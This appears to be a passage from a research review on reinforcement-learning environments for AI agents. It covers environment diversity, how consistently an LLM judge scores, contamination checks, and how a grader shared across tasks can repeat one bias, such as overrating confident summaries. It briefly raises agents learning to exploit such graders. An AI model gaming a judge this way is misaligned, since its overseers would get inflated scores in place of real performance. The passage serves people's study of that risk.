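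*Agent World Model* (2026) compares the code of 1,000 generated environments and finds little overlap. No two contain functions with a similar structure, and the most similar pair shares about a third of its vocabulary, partly because all the programs use the same language and framework. However, the rewards all come from a language model that judges the agent's work with the help of code checks. When three candidate judges each scored the same 100 attempts five times, GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores 91.2% of the time. This suggests it makes few random errors, but a consistent judge also repeats its systematic errors. If it scores confident summaries too highly, for instance, it will do so in all 1,000 environments, however different their code is.

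*SCALECUA* (2026) checks for near-duplicates and reused graders between its training tasks and the benchmarks it reports, and finds near-duplicates in fewer than 0.4% of cases. This check protects the benchmark scores but gives little information about how much the training tasks share with one another. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines diversity as broad coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording, but doesn't include graders in that definition. It warns that uniform environments teach surface patterns.

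No one appears to have published a measurement of how many tasks in an agent's training mix share a template, a harness and a grader, or of how strongly this sharing correlates what the tasks reward. A developer could easily count these tasks, because it knows where each one came from. It could also test graders the way researchers test harnesses, by training an agent with some graders and scoring its work with the others.
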